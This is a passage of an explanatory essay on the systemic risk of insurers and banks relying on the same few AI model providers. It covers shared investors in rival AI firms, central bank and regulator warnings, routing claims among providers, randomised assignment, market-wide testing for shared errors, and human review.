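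Other economists dispute the estimate. The measure of common ownership combined investors' stakes with each airline's share of a route's passengers, and fares and passenger shares can affect each other. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) found that the link with fares came from the passenger shares, not from ownership. Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer (2017) also found no evidence that common ownership raised fares. The mechanism is plausible, but the airline evidence is too contested to support a prediction about AI prices.

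### Shared investors in rival AI providers

Some companies invest in competing AI providers. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI. Three weeks later, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion. Nvidia had already announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic while selling it computing power. Later funding rounds will have changed these stakes, and the "up to" figures were planned maximums rather than shareholdings.

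These stakes probably give the investors only a weak reason to discourage price competition. Suppose Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI and 2% of Anthropic. If a price cut earned OpenAI $10 million and cost Anthropic $12 million, Microsoft would gain $2.7 million on one stake and lose $0.24 million on the other, so it would still want the cut. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers, so they also benefit when lower prices lead customers to use more AI.

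All of these investors also gain if customers send every claim to more models, and competition doesn't remove that shared interest. A 2025 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission warned that cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic could cause other problems, by making it more expensive for the AI companies to switch clouds and by giving the investors access to sensitive business information.

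The insurer's larger risk is probably that its providers could run short of money at the same time. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft when Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to judge, and that interlinked ownership makes the industry's finances opaque. If AI share prices fell sharply, the same investors might cut support for several providers at once. Those providers could then raise prices, retire models early or keep less spare capacity, even if their models shared no technical fault.

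The insurer can't prevent that, but it can ask who finances each provider as well as who hosts it.

### A customer who buys from everyone

An index fund holds good and bad companies alike, and critics say this weakens the reward for being good. Similarly, if an insurer always divides its claims equally among three providers at 10p an answer, each provider earns about £33 a day, whether its model is the best or the worst of the three.

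The insurer can give more work to a better model, whereas an index fund generally has to hold a company for as long as the company is in the index. The insurer could send 600 claims a day to the model that does best in its regular test and 200 to each of the others. Being the best would then be worth an extra £40 a day, or about £14,600 a year. A large provider would notice if thousands of customers did this, though not if only one did.

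The insurer may not have to move any work if providers believe it could. That threat is weaker when switching is hard, and many companies in VentureBeat's survey needed weeks of engineering to change models. A tested substitute therefore gives the insurer some bargaining power as well as protection against outages.

Rewarding the best provider can also cause trouble if the same one wins every insurer's test, because 60% of the whole market's claims would then depend on one model. But the other two providers would still share 40% of the business, which helps them survive and improve. If every insurer sent all its claims to the winner, the losers might leave the market, and nobody would have a substitute. So it is useful for insurers to give some business to second-best providers, as long as their models are good enough for the work.

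### What financial authorities have said

Financial authorities now treat shared dependence on AI as a risk to the whole system. In October 2026 Christine Lagarde, who heads both the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Systemic Risk Board, spoke about it. The board's scientific advisers have warned that firms with similar models could react to a shock in the same way and make price movements larger, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI, but only 5% of asset managers in one survey had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over trades or investment recommendations. Most of this risk therefore still lies in the future.

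Firms can also share a risk when they use the same AI provider for different jobs, according to a November 2026 ECB study reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If one bank uses a model to detect fraud and another uses it to assess borrowers, their mistakes may look unrelated, but an outage would leave both without the model. The study called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

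Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. He told firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). A group convened by the Bank of England concluded that the small number of suppliers "arises from underlying characteristics of AI provision", according to Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*. If that is right, telling every firm to add a provider will mostly send them to the same few companies.

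Different kinds of AI can also behave very differently in a panic. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that programs that learn by trial and error coordinated closely but were prone to something like bank runs. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour varied more and was harder to predict. Variety may therefore prevent a run but make it harder for a regulator to predict what will happen.

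### Remedies beyond one organisation

In the storm example, giving each of the ten insurers a different trio of models cuts the chance of total failure by a factor of about 60, from 2.8% to 0.046%. This assumes that the models' errors are independent. If there is a 1% chance that something misleads all five models at once, and each is still wrong 10% of the time overall, using different trios reduces the chance of total failure only from 3.3% to 1.0%. That reduction is still worth having if the drawbacks are small, but it wouldn't justify making an insurer use a clearly worse model.

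Competing insurers would need legal advice before agreeing on who uses which provider. A regulator could instead publish the share of the market that depends on each provider, so that insurers could avoid the most widely used one. It could also lower capital requirements for insurers with unusual arrangements, though it would first have to check that the unusual models were good.

Random assignment needs no agreement. The philosopher Kathleen Creel favours having each firm randomise some of its screening, so that the same people don't fail everywhere. In the example of the 1,000 drivers, picking a model at random leaves 18 drivers with no policy, compared with 28 under the shared vote. But each insurer makes 100 wrong refusals instead of 28, which is a lot of extra mistakes for the sake of helping ten people. Giving each insurer its own model leaves only one driver without a policy and causes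 no more mistakes than random assignment.

Hedden and Raghavan also question whether fairness requires a lottery when some applicants have a stronger claim than others. An insurer could reduce both problems by randomising only borderline cases, so that drivers with a clear claim to a policy would face no lottery.

Reporting dependencies to a regulator would reveal risks that no single firm can see. Suppose each of the ten insurers names its main model, host and standby. Each list may look sensible, but if all ten name the same standby, its provider may not have the capacity to serve them when they all switch at once. Reports should therefore include the host, the router and the capacity the firm has reserved, as well as the provider's name. An attacker could use the collected reports to see which systems the firms depend on, so the regulator would have to guard them carefully.

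A regulator could find shared mistakes by sending the same 1,000 invented applications through every insurer's system and counting the applications that every system wrongly refuses. This would apply Toups and colleagues' method to a whole market. The test could also show whether the applicants refused everywhere have something in common, such as an unusual job or a foreign driving licence.

Insurers could also leave some decisions to people, but people don't always provide an independent check. Toups and colleagues compared AI systems with dermatologists who judged the same skin images, and the doctors' results were even more alike than the systems'. But the systems' results were more alike for darker skin than for lighter skin, and the doctors' weren't.

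Human assessors add most when they use evidence that the models don't have, such as by phoning the driver or inspecting the car. Each insurer could give every rejected applicant the right to such a review, and send a small random share of ordinary applications straight to human assessors. The random share would keep the assessors in practice and give the insurer some decisions that no model had influenced.
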